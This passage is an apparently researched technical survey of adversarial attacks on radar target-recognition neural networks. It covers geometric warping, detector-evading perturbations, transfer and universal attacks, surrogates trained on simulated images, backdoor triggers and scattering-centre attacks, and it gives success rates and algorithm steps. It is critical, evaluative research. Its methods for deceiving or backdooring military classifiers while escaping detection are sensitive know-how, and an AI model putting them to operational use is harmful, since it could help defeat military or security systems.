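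1. It lays a grid of three by three cells over the image and puts a control point at the centre of each. The middle cell holds the vehicle and the other eight hold the background.
2. It shifts the control points a little. A thin-plate spline, a formula that imitates the bending of a thin metal sheet, spreads the shifts smoothly over all the other pixels.
3. It computes how the network's loss would change if each control point moved further, averages this over several warped copies, and adds some momentum from earlier steps to even out the noise.
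4. It moves the points in the direction that raises the loss. If a point has gone too far it is pulled back, and the limit is tight for the middle point and loose for the other eight.

SRAW searches over only eighteen numbers, two coordinates for each of nine points. The linear explanation of adversarial examples relies on thousands of tiny pixel changes that add up, but SRAW cannot choose such changes freely. It still fooled eight networks on 78.62 percent of the images they had classified correctly, from 70.59 percent on ConvNeXt to 85.94 percent on Swin-T. The networks are therefore vulnerable to smooth geometric changes as well as to patterns that resemble noise. ConvNeXt and DenseNet, the two least vulnerable networks, were also the most accurate on clean images, so complexity alone is a poor predictor of vulnerability.

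The best of eight competing attacks averaged 74.11 percent, but this comparison is less convincing than the main result. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the maximum allowed, so that limit can be calculated from the reported image quality. A peak signal-to-noise ratio of 31.24 decibels corresponds to about seven brightness steps out of 255. With roughly that limit, PGD averaged only 72.95 percent, although in the NUDT tests it had fooled MobileNetV2 on every image with a ninth of it. MobileNetV2 is not among Fudan's eight networks, which may be harder to fool, but it is more likely that the competing attacks ran below full strength.

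SRAW's images scored best on two of three measures of visual quality and slightly worse than those of four rivals on the third. The attack also worked well against defences on ResNet. Adversarial training against PGD cut SRAW's success rate from 81.73 to 62.95 percent and PGD's from 79.13 to 48.33 percent. This is expected because the training prepared the network for added patterns, not for bending.

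The experiment gives only indirect evidence that reliance on the background causes the weakness. When Zhang and colleagues loosened the limits on movement, success rose for the vehicle as well as for the background. A cleaner test would train the same networks on vehicles placed against many kinds of ground and see whether SRAW loses its advantage. If it did, the attack's success would reflect a flaw in MSTAR more than a flaw in radar recognition. A network that depends on familiar ground would be a poor military tool in any case, because it could fail without any attack once a vehicle drove somewhere new.

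The Fudan team acknowledges that such a warp is still difficult to produce physically, and suggests deceptive jamming as a possible method. The echoes from a whole patch of ground would have to shift smoothly while the vehicle's echoes stayed almost in place.

### How much concealment costs: the NUDT fidelity study

Su and colleagues sought a balance between misleading a network and escaping notice, using an attack that is not purely white-box. They split MSTAR into 2,782 images for the attacker and 2,776 for the owner of the target network, and computed the perturbations on several surrogate models at once. At its most effective, the attack reduced the target networks' average accuracy to 8.96 percent, slightly worse than guessing among ten classes.

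They then weighed accuracy against visible damage, measured with LPIPS, which compares two images by the responses they produce inside a neural network. An LPIPS of zero means no difference. The team used an optimisation program to find the Pareto set, the settings at which neither accuracy nor LPIPS could be lowered without raising the other. To choose among these, they trained YOLOv10, a network that locates objects in images, to detect perturbations, and took the strongest setting that it still missed. At that setting, accuracy was 28.81 percent, LPIPS 0.407 and the perturbation strength 0.031, or about 8/255. Limiting the attack to what the detector missed thus raised the target network's accuracy by some twenty percentage points.

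Su and colleagues write that this setting remains effective under "six different defense strategies", but the six methods named in their results table (FGSM, I-FGSM, MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM, PGD and VT) are attack algorithms, not defenses. I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM are versions of FGSM that take repeated steps, and VT (variance tuning) is a way to make attacks transfer better.

The numbers point to an explanation. A separate table gives the best compromise for three different detectors, and the results of both tables can be sorted together by strength:

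| Name in the tables | Listed as | Strength | LPIPS | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | detector | 0.0452 | 0.570 | 12.37% |
| FGSM | defence | 0.0369 | 0.469 | 19.90% |
| I-FGSM | defence | 0.0342 | 0.444 | 23.25% |
| MI-FGSM | defence | 0.0338 | 0.439 | 24.05% |
| NI-FGSM | defence | 0.0330 | 0.431 | 25.19% |
| DETR | detector | 0.0330 | 0.431 | 25.19% |
| PGD | defence | 0.0315 | 0.416 | 27.41% |
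| VT | defence | 0.0310 | 0.407 | 28.81% |
| YOLOv10 | detector | 0.0310 | 0.407 | 28.81% |

All nine rows lie on a single curve, with accuracy rising steadily as strength falls, and two pairs of rows are identical. Six differently hardened networks would be unlikely to produce that pattern. Every row appears to be a point from the same Pareto set, measured on the same unhardened classifiers, with only the detector's sensitivity varying. The "defence strategies" would then be six ways of making the example images used to train the detector to recognise perturbations. This is an inference, but it fits the figures closely.

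On this reading, the study shows that perturbations that evade six versions of a detector still mislead an ordinary classifier. It does not show that they would defeat a classifier hardened by adversarial training or any other method. The strength of 0.031 does not apply to all six detectors, since the table gives a different strength for each. The 28.81 percent figure also applies to only one detector. An attacker who had to evade only Faster R-CNN could reduce accuracy to 12.37 percent.

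### What a nearby boundary means

The common finding of these experiments is geometric. A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each class, and Sun and colleagues define its robustness as the average distance from an image to the edge of its region:

ρ(f) = average over x of ‖r(x)‖

Here r(x) is the smallest perturbation that changes the class that the network f assigns to the image x. A successful attack of size ε proves that ‖r(x)‖ is at most ε, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is larger, since a better search might have succeeded. The white-box studies contain thousands of successes at small ε, so it is safe to conclude that the decision boundaries of ordinary radar classifiers lie very close to real images.

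Sun and colleagues explain why adversarial examples are hard to avoid. VGG-16, a common network, accepts colour images of 224 by 224 pixels with eight bits per colour channel, which allows 2 to the power of 1,204,224 different inputs. Training on a few thousand images determines the network's decision boundary near those images but leaves it almost arbitrary elsewhere. The network's boundary therefore differs from the true one in many places, and adversarial examples lie in the regions between the two.

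The experiments do not show that an opponent could achieve the same results without access to the image file. Someone who had broken into the enemy's computers would have that access, but could also use more direct methods, such as deleting the vehicle from the image or changing the label after the network had assigned it.

The upper bound does not hold for a physical attacker. Most small pixel patterns cannot be produced by any set of radar echoes, so the attacker has far fewer perturbations to choose from. But the attacker need not keep them small. A metal reflector can create a spot far brighter than a limit of 8/255 would allow. A network might therefore fail every white-box test yet be hard to fool in the field, or the reverse.

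### Does it matter whether anyone can see the change?

Nearly all these papers require the changes to be invisible, but researchers disagree on whether this is easier with radar images. Sun and colleagues expect it to be easier because people find radar images hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues expect it to be harder because radar images contain so little information that an effective change has to be fairly strong. These studies measure visibility with formulas such as LPIPS and structural similarity, which were developed for ordinary pictures. Showing clean and altered images to trained radar analysts would be a better test.

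Perturbations may also not need to be invisible to people. Sun and colleagues write that satellites and drones now deliver more images than experts can read in time, that automatic analysis is already entering intelligence production, and that recognition software will increasingly run on the aircraft or satellite itself and select the data of interest. If software discards an image as empty or harmless, no analyst sees it, and an obvious perturbation works as well as a faint one. The attacker then has to worry about other software, such as a program that checks for anomalies. The detector in the NUDT study is therefore a more realistic test than a human eye, although the study still measured damage to the image with LPIPS.

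Keeping the alteration faint still has some value when a person reviews what the software has flagged. An analyst or later auditor who opens an image labelled "truck" and finds a strange pattern across it will distrust the label, and may collect the image for retraining. An attacker who wants to pass a tank off as a truck on an analyst's screen therefore has to deceive the analyst as well as the software, whereas deceiving the software is enough to hide a vehicle from an automatic search. The published fooling rates measure only how often the software is deceived.

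## Experiments with limited knowledge of the model, or with access to its training data

In a war, an attacker would be unlikely to have a copy of the opponent's network, so experiments that withhold it come closer to the military case. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that most attack studies on radar images assumed full knowledge of the network, and that attacks without this knowledge usually took long to compute and succeeded less often. Success rates in experiments that withhold the network range from about 3 percent to over 90 percent, and much of the difference comes from how similar the attacker's surrogate network is to the one under attack.

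### How a transfer attack works and why it often fails

To train a surrogate, the attacker needs labelled images of the kinds of vehicle that the victim probably recognises. The attacker then computes a perturbation on the surrogate and uses it against the victim, with no feedback on whether it worked. This can succeed because networks trained for the same task learn some of the same features, but it often fails because the perturbation also exploits quirks of the surrogate that the victim lacks. In *Black-box Attack Algorithm for SAR-ATR Deep Neural Networks Based on MI-FGSM*, the PLA Information Engineering University team in Zhengzhou compares this with overfitting. The perturbation works on the surrogate but not on the victim, much as an overfitted network does well on its training images and badly on new ones.

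In the linear model described earlier, if all weights have the same size and brightening a pixel changes the loss in the same direction in both networks for a share p of the pixels, the victim's score moves by only 2p − 1 times the white-box shift. When p is 60 percent, a perturbation of 4/255 shifts the score by 0.24 instead of 1.2. That is still far more than random noise achieves, but the attacker would need about 20/255 to recover the full effect. Transfer experiments therefore tend to allow changes of around 16/255, several times what white-box attacks need.

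Perturbations are harder to transfer between networks when the images come from radar. The Zhengzhou team argues that speckle gives a network many fine features that do not carry over to other networks, so a perturbation that relies on them transfers badly. Zheng and colleagues at Beijing Institute of Technology add that it is easier to overfit a perturbation to the surrogate with radar images because they have a single brightness channel, whereas photographs have three colour channels.

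### Momentum, varied speckle and groups of surrogates

Most remedies adapt methods that help networks generalise. Momentum, the basis of an attack called MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients:

g(t+1) = μ · g(t) + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁

Here J is the surrogate's loss, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and μ sets how much of the previous g to keep. Each step follows the sign of g rather than that of the latest gradient, so a direction that helped only once soon loses its influence.

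Another remedy is to vary the image between steps, so that the perturbation cannot depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. DI-FGSM resizes and pads the image at random. The Zhengzhou attack varies the speckle. Half the time, it smooths the image with a Lee filter, a standard tool for removing speckle, and multiplies the result by new random noise. The attack in *MAS-PD*, a paper on vision transformers (networks that cut an image into patches), leaves out some patches at each step, which worked better than using them all.

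Feature-level attacks disrupt the outputs of the surrogate's middle layers instead of its final output. They assume that different networks have more similar features in these layers than decision boundaries. An attacker can also add up the scores of several surrogates and search for a perturbation that fools all of them.

The Zhengzhou team combined varied speckle, momentum and groups with a search that computes each gradient one step ahead. They trained ten networks on MSTAR and let the attack change each pixel by up to 0.06, or about 15/255. The table gives success rates for their attack and three of the six attacks they compared it with. The third column averages all 90 pairings of a surrogate with a different victim. The last column averages ten tests, each using nine networks together as surrogates to attack the tenth.

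| Attack | On the surrogate itself | One surrogate, another victim | Nine surrogates, another victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast C&W | 97.5–100% | 11% | 34% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 22% | 54% |
| DI-FGSM | 98–100% | 27% | 62% |
| Zhengzhou attack | 100% | 38% | 77% |

Near-perfect success on the surrogate is therefore weak evidence of success on other models. Fast C&W probably does worst because its small changes leave the image just across the surrogate's decision boundary. Using a group of surrogates also helped more than refining the search. The group added 32 percentage points to plain MI-FGSM, while the refinements added 16 with a single surrogate.

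The choice of surrogate also matters a lot. The Zhengzhou attack averaged 63 percent when computed on VGG16 but only 25 percent on MobileNet. An attacker without feedback would not know which surrogate to choose, and the literature has no firm rule. *SAIPAS* (2025), which simulates reflectors around a vehicle, found that small A-ConvNet surrogates transferred well, even beating a white-box attack on AlexNet, but in the Zhengzhou tests A-ConvNet averaged a mediocre 31 percent.

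The team repeated the group test on ship images with five networks and got between 62 and 88 percent. These results are weaker evidence because the test set had 86 images and the networks classified only about 70 percent of them correctly before any attack.

### TAN and targeted attacks

NUDT's college in Hefei took a different approach in *TAN* (2023), short for Transferable Adversarial Network. The Hefei team trained two networks against each other. A generator adds a perturbation to the image, and an attenuator then distorts the result to make the surrogate recognise the vehicle again. The attenuator also has to leave ordinary images recognisable, so it cannot simply destroy the picture. The generator has to fool the surrogate both before and after this distortion, while keeping the change small:

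L_G = 0.25 · L(attacked image) + 0.25 · L(attacked image after distortion) + 0.5 · ‖x̃ − x‖₂

The two L terms fall as the surrogate becomes less confident in the true class, and the last term is the L2 size of the perturbation. The idea is that if a perturbation survives the worst distortion the attenuator can find, it probably does not depend on quirks of one network.

The team used each of six networks in turn as the surrogate. The most resistant victim recognised 11 to 27 percent of the attacked images, depending on the surrogate. With six older attacks, the corresponding figures were 34 to 69 percent. The perturbations had an average L2 norm below 3.7. A norm of 3.7 is equivalent to changing every pixel of a 128 by 128 image by about 7/255, although TAN concentrates the change on the vehicle. Once trained, the generator needs about two milliseconds per image.

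TAN also did well at the harder task of making the victim assign a wrong label chosen by the attacker. Even the least affected victim assigned the chosen label to 48 to 66 percent of images, depending on the surrogate, compared with 13 to 22 percent under the older attacks. About 10 percent would get that label without any attack, because the test includes vehicles that belong to the chosen class.

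In 2025, Zheng and colleagues found targeted transfer much harder. They attacked six networks using one surrogate, AMS-CNN, which was designed for radar images, and limited perturbations to 16/255. Their method adds a "contrastive" term to the loss, which moves the surrogate's scores for the attacked image closer to those for the same image blended with a piece of the clean one, and further from those for pieces of other images. On AlexNet this raised the success rate from 14.9 to 17.9 percent, or about thirty more successes among 1,000 test images, an improvement they call large. Momentum gave almost no benefit, but DI-FGSM's random resizing helped noticeably.

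Zheng's team also describes its study as the first of its kind on radar images, although the Hefei team had published targeted transfer results two years earlier. The gap between the two studies' results is hard to explain fully. The Hefei team's method, TAN, trains a generator on the whole dataset and doesn't cap the change in any single pixel, and the two teams attacked mostly different networks. The low success rates in Zheng's study resemble those of the older attacks in the Hefei tests, which suggests that ordinary gradient methods seldom make an unseen network produce a chosen error, such as labelling a tank as a truck.

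### Hidden help from the victim's training data

In the Hefei team's experiments, the surrogate and the victims were all trained on the same MSTAR images, although the team writes that TAN attacks networks "without any prior knowledge". The Zhengzhou and Beijing studies also used MSTAR for both surrogates and victims. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues found the same problem in research on ordinary photographs (*On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, 2025). Many supposedly black-box attacks use the victim's training data or the number of classes it distinguishes, so their results do not show what an attacker without that information could do.

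The advantage is probably larger for radar. MSTAR has few vehicles, a narrow range of viewing angles and backgrounds that help identify the vehicle, so networks trained on it, including an attacker's surrogate, have many of the same accidental weaknesses. The NUDT study by Su and colleagues gave the attacker and the network's owner different halves of MSTAR, but both halves came from the same radar programme.

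### One pattern for many images

In the 2022 paper *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack*, NUDT researchers in Changsha attacked eight MSTAR networks without using the networks' weights, design or training data. They also used SARSIM, a set of simulated radar images of bulldozers, cars, Humvees, tanks and trucks. They computed a universal perturbation, a single pattern to add to every image. Some of the algorithms they tested need no images to compute the pattern. These "data-free" methods look for a pattern that strongly excites the surrogate's internal features, in the hope that it will drown out the features of any real vehicle.

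With each pixel changing by at most 16/255, a single pattern fooled the eight networks on 64.6 percent of images on average. That seems remarkable for so little knowledge, but the team also tested random noise with the same maximum change. The table compares the two for one version of the attack:

| Victim | Fooled by the universal pattern | Fooled by uniform random noise |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 79.6% | 62.9% |
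| ShuffleNetV2 | 76.6% | 72.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 75.0% | 44.4% |
| AlexNet | 68.2% | 24.5% |
| ResNet50 | 67.0% | 2.6% |
| VGG11 | 51.2% | 6.4% |
| SqueezeNet | 43.0% | 0.2% |
| A-ConvNet | 38.3% | 0% |

ShuffleNetV2 failed almost as often on plain noise as on the pattern, so its 76.6 percent failure rate mostly reflects a network too fragile for use in any real radar. The results for A-ConvNet and SqueezeNet are better evidence of a transferable weakness, because noise hardly affected them but the pattern still fooled them on about 40 percent of images.

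The pattern's effect also varied widely between vehicles. It fooled A-ConvNet on 78 of 100 images of the 2S1 howitzer and 76 of the D7 bulldozer, but on none of the T72 tank. This is because the pattern itself resembles certain classes. It pushed images towards the BMP2 infantry fighting vehicle on all eight networks and towards the T72 on seven, so vehicles already in those classes mostly kept their labels. The pattern would therefore be a poor way to hide a T72. It might make a bulldozer look like a fighting vehicle, which could be useful for a decoy but would draw attention to anything an army wanted to conceal.

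The team tested how well the pattern worked under interference. Multiplicative noise, which behaves like speckle, cut the average fooling rate for the same version from 62 to 47 percent. After median filtering, a common way of smoothing an image, the average was 64 percent, and the rate on A-ConvNet rose from 38 to 55 percent.

### Surrogates trained only on simulated images

The test with the most realistic attacker also comes from NUDT. In *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) assume that an army would not have the enemy's network or radar images, but would know the exact shape and materials of its own vehicles and could calculate how they would look to a radar. The calculation also needs the radar's frequency, resolution and viewing angle. The team expects an attacker to get these from intelligence and intercepted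 signals, and from the orbit if the radar is on a satellite.

They tested this with SAMPLE, a public dataset from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. It has 1,345 pairs of images of ten vehicles, including the American M1 and M60 tanks and the Soviet T72. One image in each pair is a radar measurement and the other is a simulation of the same vehicle from the same direction. The two look alike but differ in brightness and detail, because the simulation only approximates how the vehicle scatters radar waves.

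The team trained eleven victims on the measured images and the surrogates on the simulated ones. For each pair they computed a perturbation on the simulated image, added it to the measured image and gave the result to the victims. For comparison, they also ran the usual test, in which the surrogate learns from the measured images too. The table gives average success against the eleven victims with a ResNet-18 surrogate and a limit of 16/255:

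| Attack | How it works | Surrogate trained on measured images | Surrogate trained on simulated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | repeated gradient steps | 51.9% | 25.0% |
| TI | gradient steps, smoothed to tolerate small shifts of the image | 78.7% | 42.5% |
| CDA | trained generator | 79.5% | 39.5% |
| BIA | trained generator aimed at middle-layer features | 79.0% | 41.1% |
| DF-UA | universal pattern | 47.5% | 28.2% |
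| CS-UA | universal pattern | 48.0% | 25.7% |

Every attack's success rate fell by 41 to 52 percent. The best result fell from about 80 percent to a little over 40. Much of the success in ordinary transfer tests therefore depends on the attacker having the victim's own data.

Knowing the victim's design did not make up for the missing data. When the surrogate and the victim were both ResNet-18, PGD succeeded on only 19.9 percent of images, less than its average over all eleven victims. Fragility in white-box tests was also a poor predictor of vulnerability in this experiment. MobileNetV2 had failed on every image in the earlier NUDT white-box experiment, with perturbations of less than 1/255. In this one, PGD fooled it on only 11.3 percent of images, the lowest rate of all, even though the limit was about twenty times as large. The two experiments used different images, but the contrast suggests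 that a network with a nearby decision boundary can still be safe from an attacker who does not know which direction the boundary is in.

### Improving the surrogate without seeing the victim

Peng and colleagues then asked how much of the loss a clever attacker could recover. A perturbation transfers well when the surrogate's gradient points the same way as the victim's, so the attacker would like to maximise

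cos(∇L_surrogate(simulated image), ∇L_victim(measured image))

where the cosine is 1 for two gradients in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The attacker cannot compute this without the victim. The team replaced it with the average of two quantities that need only the surrogate and the simulated images. One is the similarity between the surrogate's gradient on a simulated image and on a noisy copy of it, which is high if the gradient does not depend on fine detail. The other compares the gradients of the altered surrogate and the original, which stops the alterations from erasing what the surrogate had learned about the vehicles.

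The transferability estimation attack (TEA) first retrains the surrogate so that its gradients change little when noise is added. It then adjusts how sharply the surrogate's artificial neurons switch on and how much each block of layers adds to the signal that bypasses it. It tries 50 combinations of these settings and keeps the one with the highest estimated transfer. Across a hundred random settings, the correlation between estimated transfer and actual success was 0.85 for the original surrogate and 0.94 for the retrained one.

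With PGD, TEA raised average success from 25 to 47 percent for ResNet-18, from 18 to 46 percent for the deeper ResNet-34, and from 39 to 53 percent for ConvNeXt. Combined with TI, it reached 56 to 58 percent. The team notes that the PGD results come close to those of a surrogate trained on measured images. This is generous, because it compares an improved surrogate with an unimproved one. The best attacks with measured data still reached nearly 80 percent.

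A surrogate that recognises real vehicles better is not necessarily more useful to the attacker. Adding noise to the simulated training images raised ResNet-18's accuracy on measured images from 66 to 91 percent but cut its attack success from 25 to 18 percent. With TEA, accuracy fell to 47 percent and attack success rose to 45 percent, averaged over five runs.

### How realistic the simulated-data test is

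The attacker still has several advantages in this experiment. Each perturbation comes from a simulation of the same vehicle seen from the same direction as in the measured image, whereas a real attacker would have to predict that direction. The surrogate and victim models distinguish the same ten classes, the vehicles appear only within a 70-degree range of headings, and the attacker can edit the victim's image directly. The team proposes testing mismatches in viewing geometry, image processing and vehicle types next. Attacks already transferred less well when the surrogate and victim were trained on different random 70 percent samples of the image pairs. Blurring the simulated images or adding speckle made little difference, so the team suspects that the vehicle's basic structure matters more than the quality of the simulation.

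Other features of the test may make the attacker look weaker than a real one. Every attack used a single surrogate, although the Zhengzhou results suggest that a group of surrogates would do much better. Because SAMPLE is so small, the team also trained the victims on all the measured images and then attacked those same images. All but one of the victims classified the images perfectly, and random noise fooled the networks on an average of only 0.13 percent of them. In the universal-attack study, noise of about the same strength made ShuffleNetV2 fail on 73 percent of images. Differences in image size and training may explain some of this gap, but the victims' having been trained on the same images is a likely cause, and they might be easier to fool on new ones.

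A real opponent's success rate could therefore be higher or lower than the 40 to 58 percent in these experiments. The results do show that keeping the network and its training images secret helps the defender but does not make the network safe. The team also transferred attacks that used a few simulated scattering centres, which succeeded less often than unrestricted pixel changes.

The test also does not account for a shortage of training data. Gao and colleagues point out that a country rarely has many radar images of an opponent's vehicles, so it may train its network on a handful of measurements, or start from a network that someone else trained for another purpose. Such a victim network might resemble the attacker's surrogate less than any network in these experiments, and it would also be more exposed to a different kind of attack.

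### Backdoors: attacks on the training process

In the simplest form of backdoor attack, called data poisoning, the attacker adds a trigger pattern to some of the training images and labels them all as one class, such as "truck", so that the network learns to classify images with the pattern as trucks. Tests on clean images reveal nothing unusual. In a broader form, which Gao and colleagues call a trojan attack, the attacker also changes the network's weights, its design or the training method.

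An ordinary adversarial example exploits an error that arose because the network learned features people would not use. In a backdoor attack, the attacker creates the error deliberately and so knows in advance what will trigger it.

Researchers had already shown that backdoors work on optical satellite images. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes early experiments on images of land use and road quality. It also describes a later method that blends the trigger into the image using wavelets, which split an image into coarse and fine detail. The method filters out the trigger's fine detail so that a person cannot see the change. The review also reports a physical example from research on driverless cars, where a sticker on a stop sign made a backdoored network classify the sign as a 100 km/h speed limit.

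In 2023, Gao and colleagues knew of no published backdoor study on radar images. Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *CMo-IABA*, present theirs as the first. Their method searches for a good trigger in a way that imitates evolution:

1. It creates random triggers, each a combination of pixels with random noise.
2. It judges each trigger by how often it produces the attacker's chosen label and by how little it changes the image, measured by L2.
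3. It requires the backdoored network to perform about as well on clean images as an ordinary one.
4. It combines and mutates the better triggers, and repeats the process.

They tested it on six kinds of network with MSTAR vehicles and FUSAR-Ship images, and report that it was more successful and less visible than five existing backdoor attacks. This shows that radar classifiers can learn hidden triggers, which is unsurprising because they are built and trained like the optical networks in which backdoors already worked. The experiment assumes the attacker has a great deal of control, since the third step requires both a backdoored network and a clean one to compare it with. A dishonest supplier of finished networks is more likely to have that control than an outsider who slips a few altered images into a dataset.

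### What each attack requires

| | Transfer attack | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | after training, when the radar takes its image | during training, and again when the radar takes its image |
| Access needed | none to the victim, but similar real or simulated images for a surrogate | the victim's training data, training process or a network it builds on |
| What has to appear in the image | a perturbation computed for that image, or a universal pattern | the trigger |
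| Main uncertainty | whether the victim shares the surrogate's weaknesses | whether the altered data or network reaches the victim undetected |

For an army facing a foreign military, getting access is the greater obstacle to using a backdoor, because the army would have to corrupt a dataset or network that the opponent keeps secret. The most likely route is through material the opponent gets from outside. Gao and colleagues warn that developers with few radar images often start from a ready-made network, and that an attacker could plant a backdoor there if nobody checks where the network came from. They suggest screening both the data and the networks. Further training on new images might remove the backdoor, and the attacker could not easily find out whether it had.

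If the backdoor did survive, the attacker's task in the field would be simpler, because the trigger is known years in advance and can be the same for every vehicle, whereas most transfer attacks need a new calculation for each image. Real echoes would still have to produce the trigger in the radar image, so both kinds of attack depend on whether someone on the ground can control what the radar records.

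## Perturbations built from models of radar scattering

An attacker on the ground can add or alter reflectors but cannot edit the pixels of a radar image. Since 2021, several groups have therefore limited their perturbations to those that a few reflectors could plausibly produce. The main example is the Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Attack (SMGAA), which Peng and colleagues at NUDT published in 2022. It fooled networks that had withstood faint pixel changes, but researchers dispute whether a real object would produce the bright spots it adds.

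### Why most pixel patterns match no object

A pattern in a SAR image must come from radar echoes, which rules out most of the patterns that FGSM or PGD produces. In the settings that Peng and colleagues took from MSTAR, the processor turns 85 by 85 radar measurements into 128 by 128 pixels, or more than two pixels per measurement. Neighbouring pixels therefore depend on one another, and no object can change just one. Even a small metal sphere produces a blurred spot several pixels wide with fainter side lobes around it, whereas PGD may brighten one pixel and darken the next.

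Darkening a pixel is even harder, because a reflector adds an echo. An attacker would have to cover the source of the original echo with absorbing material or supply a second echo that cancels it.

### The attributed scattering centre model

Radar engineers already had a formula for plausible echoes, the attributed scattering centre model, which dates from 1999. It gives the echo of one scattering centre as

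E(f, φ) = A · (j·f/f_c)^α · exp[−j(4πf/c)(x cos φ + y sin φ)] · sinc[(2πf/c) · L · sin(φ − φ̄)] · exp(−2πf·γ·sin φ)

Here f is the radar's frequency, f_c the middle of its frequency range, φ the angle from which it looks, and c the speed of light. The symbol j, the square root of −1, keeps track of phase, and sinc(u) means sin(u)/u. The other symbols describe the scattering centre:

- A is the amplitude, the strength of the echo.
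- x and y give the position, in distance from the radar and along the flight track. They set the phase and thus where the spot appears.
- α is the frequency dependence, which describes how the echo strengthens or weakens as the frequency rises.
- L is the length. It is zero for a point-like scatterer and positive for one whose echo spreads over several pixels.
- φ̄ is the orientation, the direction from which a long scatterer returns its strongest echo.
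- γ describes how the echo of a point-like scatterer changes with viewing angle.

Different shapes have different values of α and L:

| α | Point-like (L = 0) | Extended (L > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | corner of three plates (trihedral) | corner of two plates (dihedral) |
| 0.5 | top hat (a cylinder standing on a plate) | cylinder |
| 0 | sphere | edge seen broadside |
| −0.5 | – | diffraction at an edge |
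| −1 | diffraction at a corner | – |

A program forms an image by calculating the summed echo at each of many frequencies and angles, rearranging these values on a rectangular grid and applying an inverse Fourier transform, which converts them into spots at particular positions. Each pixel's brightness is the magnitude of the result.

The shape of a scatterer makes little difference here. MSTAR's radar sweeps 0.59 GHz around a centre of 9.6 GHz, so f/f_c never differs from 1 by more than about 3 percent, and a sphere and a three-plate corner of equal amplitude look almost the same. Peng and colleagues found that switching α between its five values did not change the fooling rate on A-ConvNet. This makes the attack easier, because it needs no special shape. It also means that the model restricts the perturbation mainly to a few blurred spots or short lines.

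### How SMGAA finds its scatterers

SMGAA keeps the usual aim of raising the network's loss but changes the scatterers' parameters instead of the pixels:

max L(X + I(Θ), y)

X is the clean image, y its true class, and I(Θ) the image of up to three added scatterers with parameters Θ. The program can calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, because the imaging model is a smooth formula. It then proceeds as follows:

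1. It creates 100 candidate sets of scatterers, with random shapes and starting positions on the vehicle or in its shadow.
2. It renders each set through the imaging model and adds the result to the clean image.
3. It moves the parameters in the direction that raises the loss, by steps of random size. It keeps every step that helps and about half of those that don't, so that the search does not get stuck.
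4. It weakens any scatterer brighter than the brightest point on the vehicle, and cuts off pixel values above the maximum.
5. It stops after 90 rounds, or earlier if the network's confidence in the true class falls below 10 percent.

In one example, the added scatterers made A-ConvNet label a 2S1 howitzer as a tank with 97.43 percent confidence. Gao and colleagues call SMGAA the first attack to build the scattering centre model into a perturbation. But Peng and colleagues themselves cite a 2021 forerunner by Dang and colleagues, which used a parametric model to fool a simple two-class recogniser that was not a neural network on 42 percent of images.

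### Fooling rates with full knowledge of the network

Peng and colleagues tested the attack on eight networks with the 1,000 MSTAR images that all eight had classified correctly. The table gives the fooling rates and, for comparison, those of PGD with a limit of 1.3 to 1.4 brightness steps out of 255:

| Network | One scatterer | Two scatterers | Three scatterers | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 67.3% | 87.4% | 93.0% | 66.1% |
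| SqueezeNet | 59.6% | 83.9% | 92.3% | 12.9% |
| A-ConvNet | 60.4% | 82.4% | 91.9% | 5.3% |
| VGG11 | 49.5% | 78.8% | 89.8% | 17.2% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 59.2% | 79.4% | 88.8% | 100% |
| ResNet50 | 50.2% | 73.2% | 85.3% | 29.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 43.8% | 69.0% | 81.7% | 99.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 39.5% | 62.8% | 74.8% | 100% |
| Average | 53.7% | 77.1% | 87.2% | 53.8% |

The networks' ranking by robustness nearly reverses between the two attacks. MobileNetV2, which failed on every image under PGD, was the most robust to the scatterers, while A-ConvNet was the most robust to PGD and failed on more than 90% of images with three scatterers. A network's robustness to faint pixel changes therefore poorly predicts its robustness to a few bright spots, which are closer to what an opponent could create.

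When A-ConvNet misclassified a target, its average confidence in the wrong class was 86.5 percent with one scatterer and 91 percent with three. The errors for each type of vehicle fell mainly into two to five classes.

### Comparison with pixel attacks

The PGD column overstates SMGAA's advantage. Peng and colleagues set PGD's per-pixel limit to the average change that the scatterers caused across the whole image. SMGAA had no per-pixel limit and could make a dark pixel as bright as the brightest point on the vehicle. PGD fooled A-ConvNet on 58.1 percent of images with a limit of 4/255, but on only 5.3 percent with the averaged limit.

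Other pixel attacks provide a fairer comparison. Sparse PGD may change pixels by any amount, but only as many pixels as contain 99 percent of the scatterers' energy, which is 96 in A-ConvNet's image format. SVA, an earlier attack by the same group, smooths its changes and keeps them near the vehicle, with the same total energy as the scatterers. DeepFool and C&W again have no fixed limit. These are the averages over the eight networks:

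| Attack | No interference | Added noise | Gaussian smoothing | Median filter | Transfer to another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMGAA, three scatterers | 87.2% | 86.8% | 70.4% | 62.7% | 25.7% |
| PGD | 53.8% | 49.4% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Sparse PGD | 80.4% | 80.0% | 39.8% | 0.2% | 44.3% |
| SVA | 85.6% | 85.1% | 83.4% | 77.0% | 38.3% |
| DeepFool | 96.1% | 30.5% | 9.0% | 4.4% | 5.1% |
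| C&W | 99.8% | 19.3% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.7% |

SMGAA did best among the attacks with a limit when it used three scatterers. With only one, it scored 53.7 percent, well below sparse PGD (65.6 percent) and SVA (80.0 percent) under the matching limits.

The scatterers survived filtering far better than most pixel changes. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated dots but preserves much of a spot several pixels wide. SVA, which has no scattering model, survived both filters even better, so the resistance seems to come from the size and smoothness of the changes rather than their physical form. The noise test was also mild, since the added noise had a standard deviation of about 2.5 brightness steps out of 255, whereas the standard deviation of speckle can equal the average brightness of the ground.

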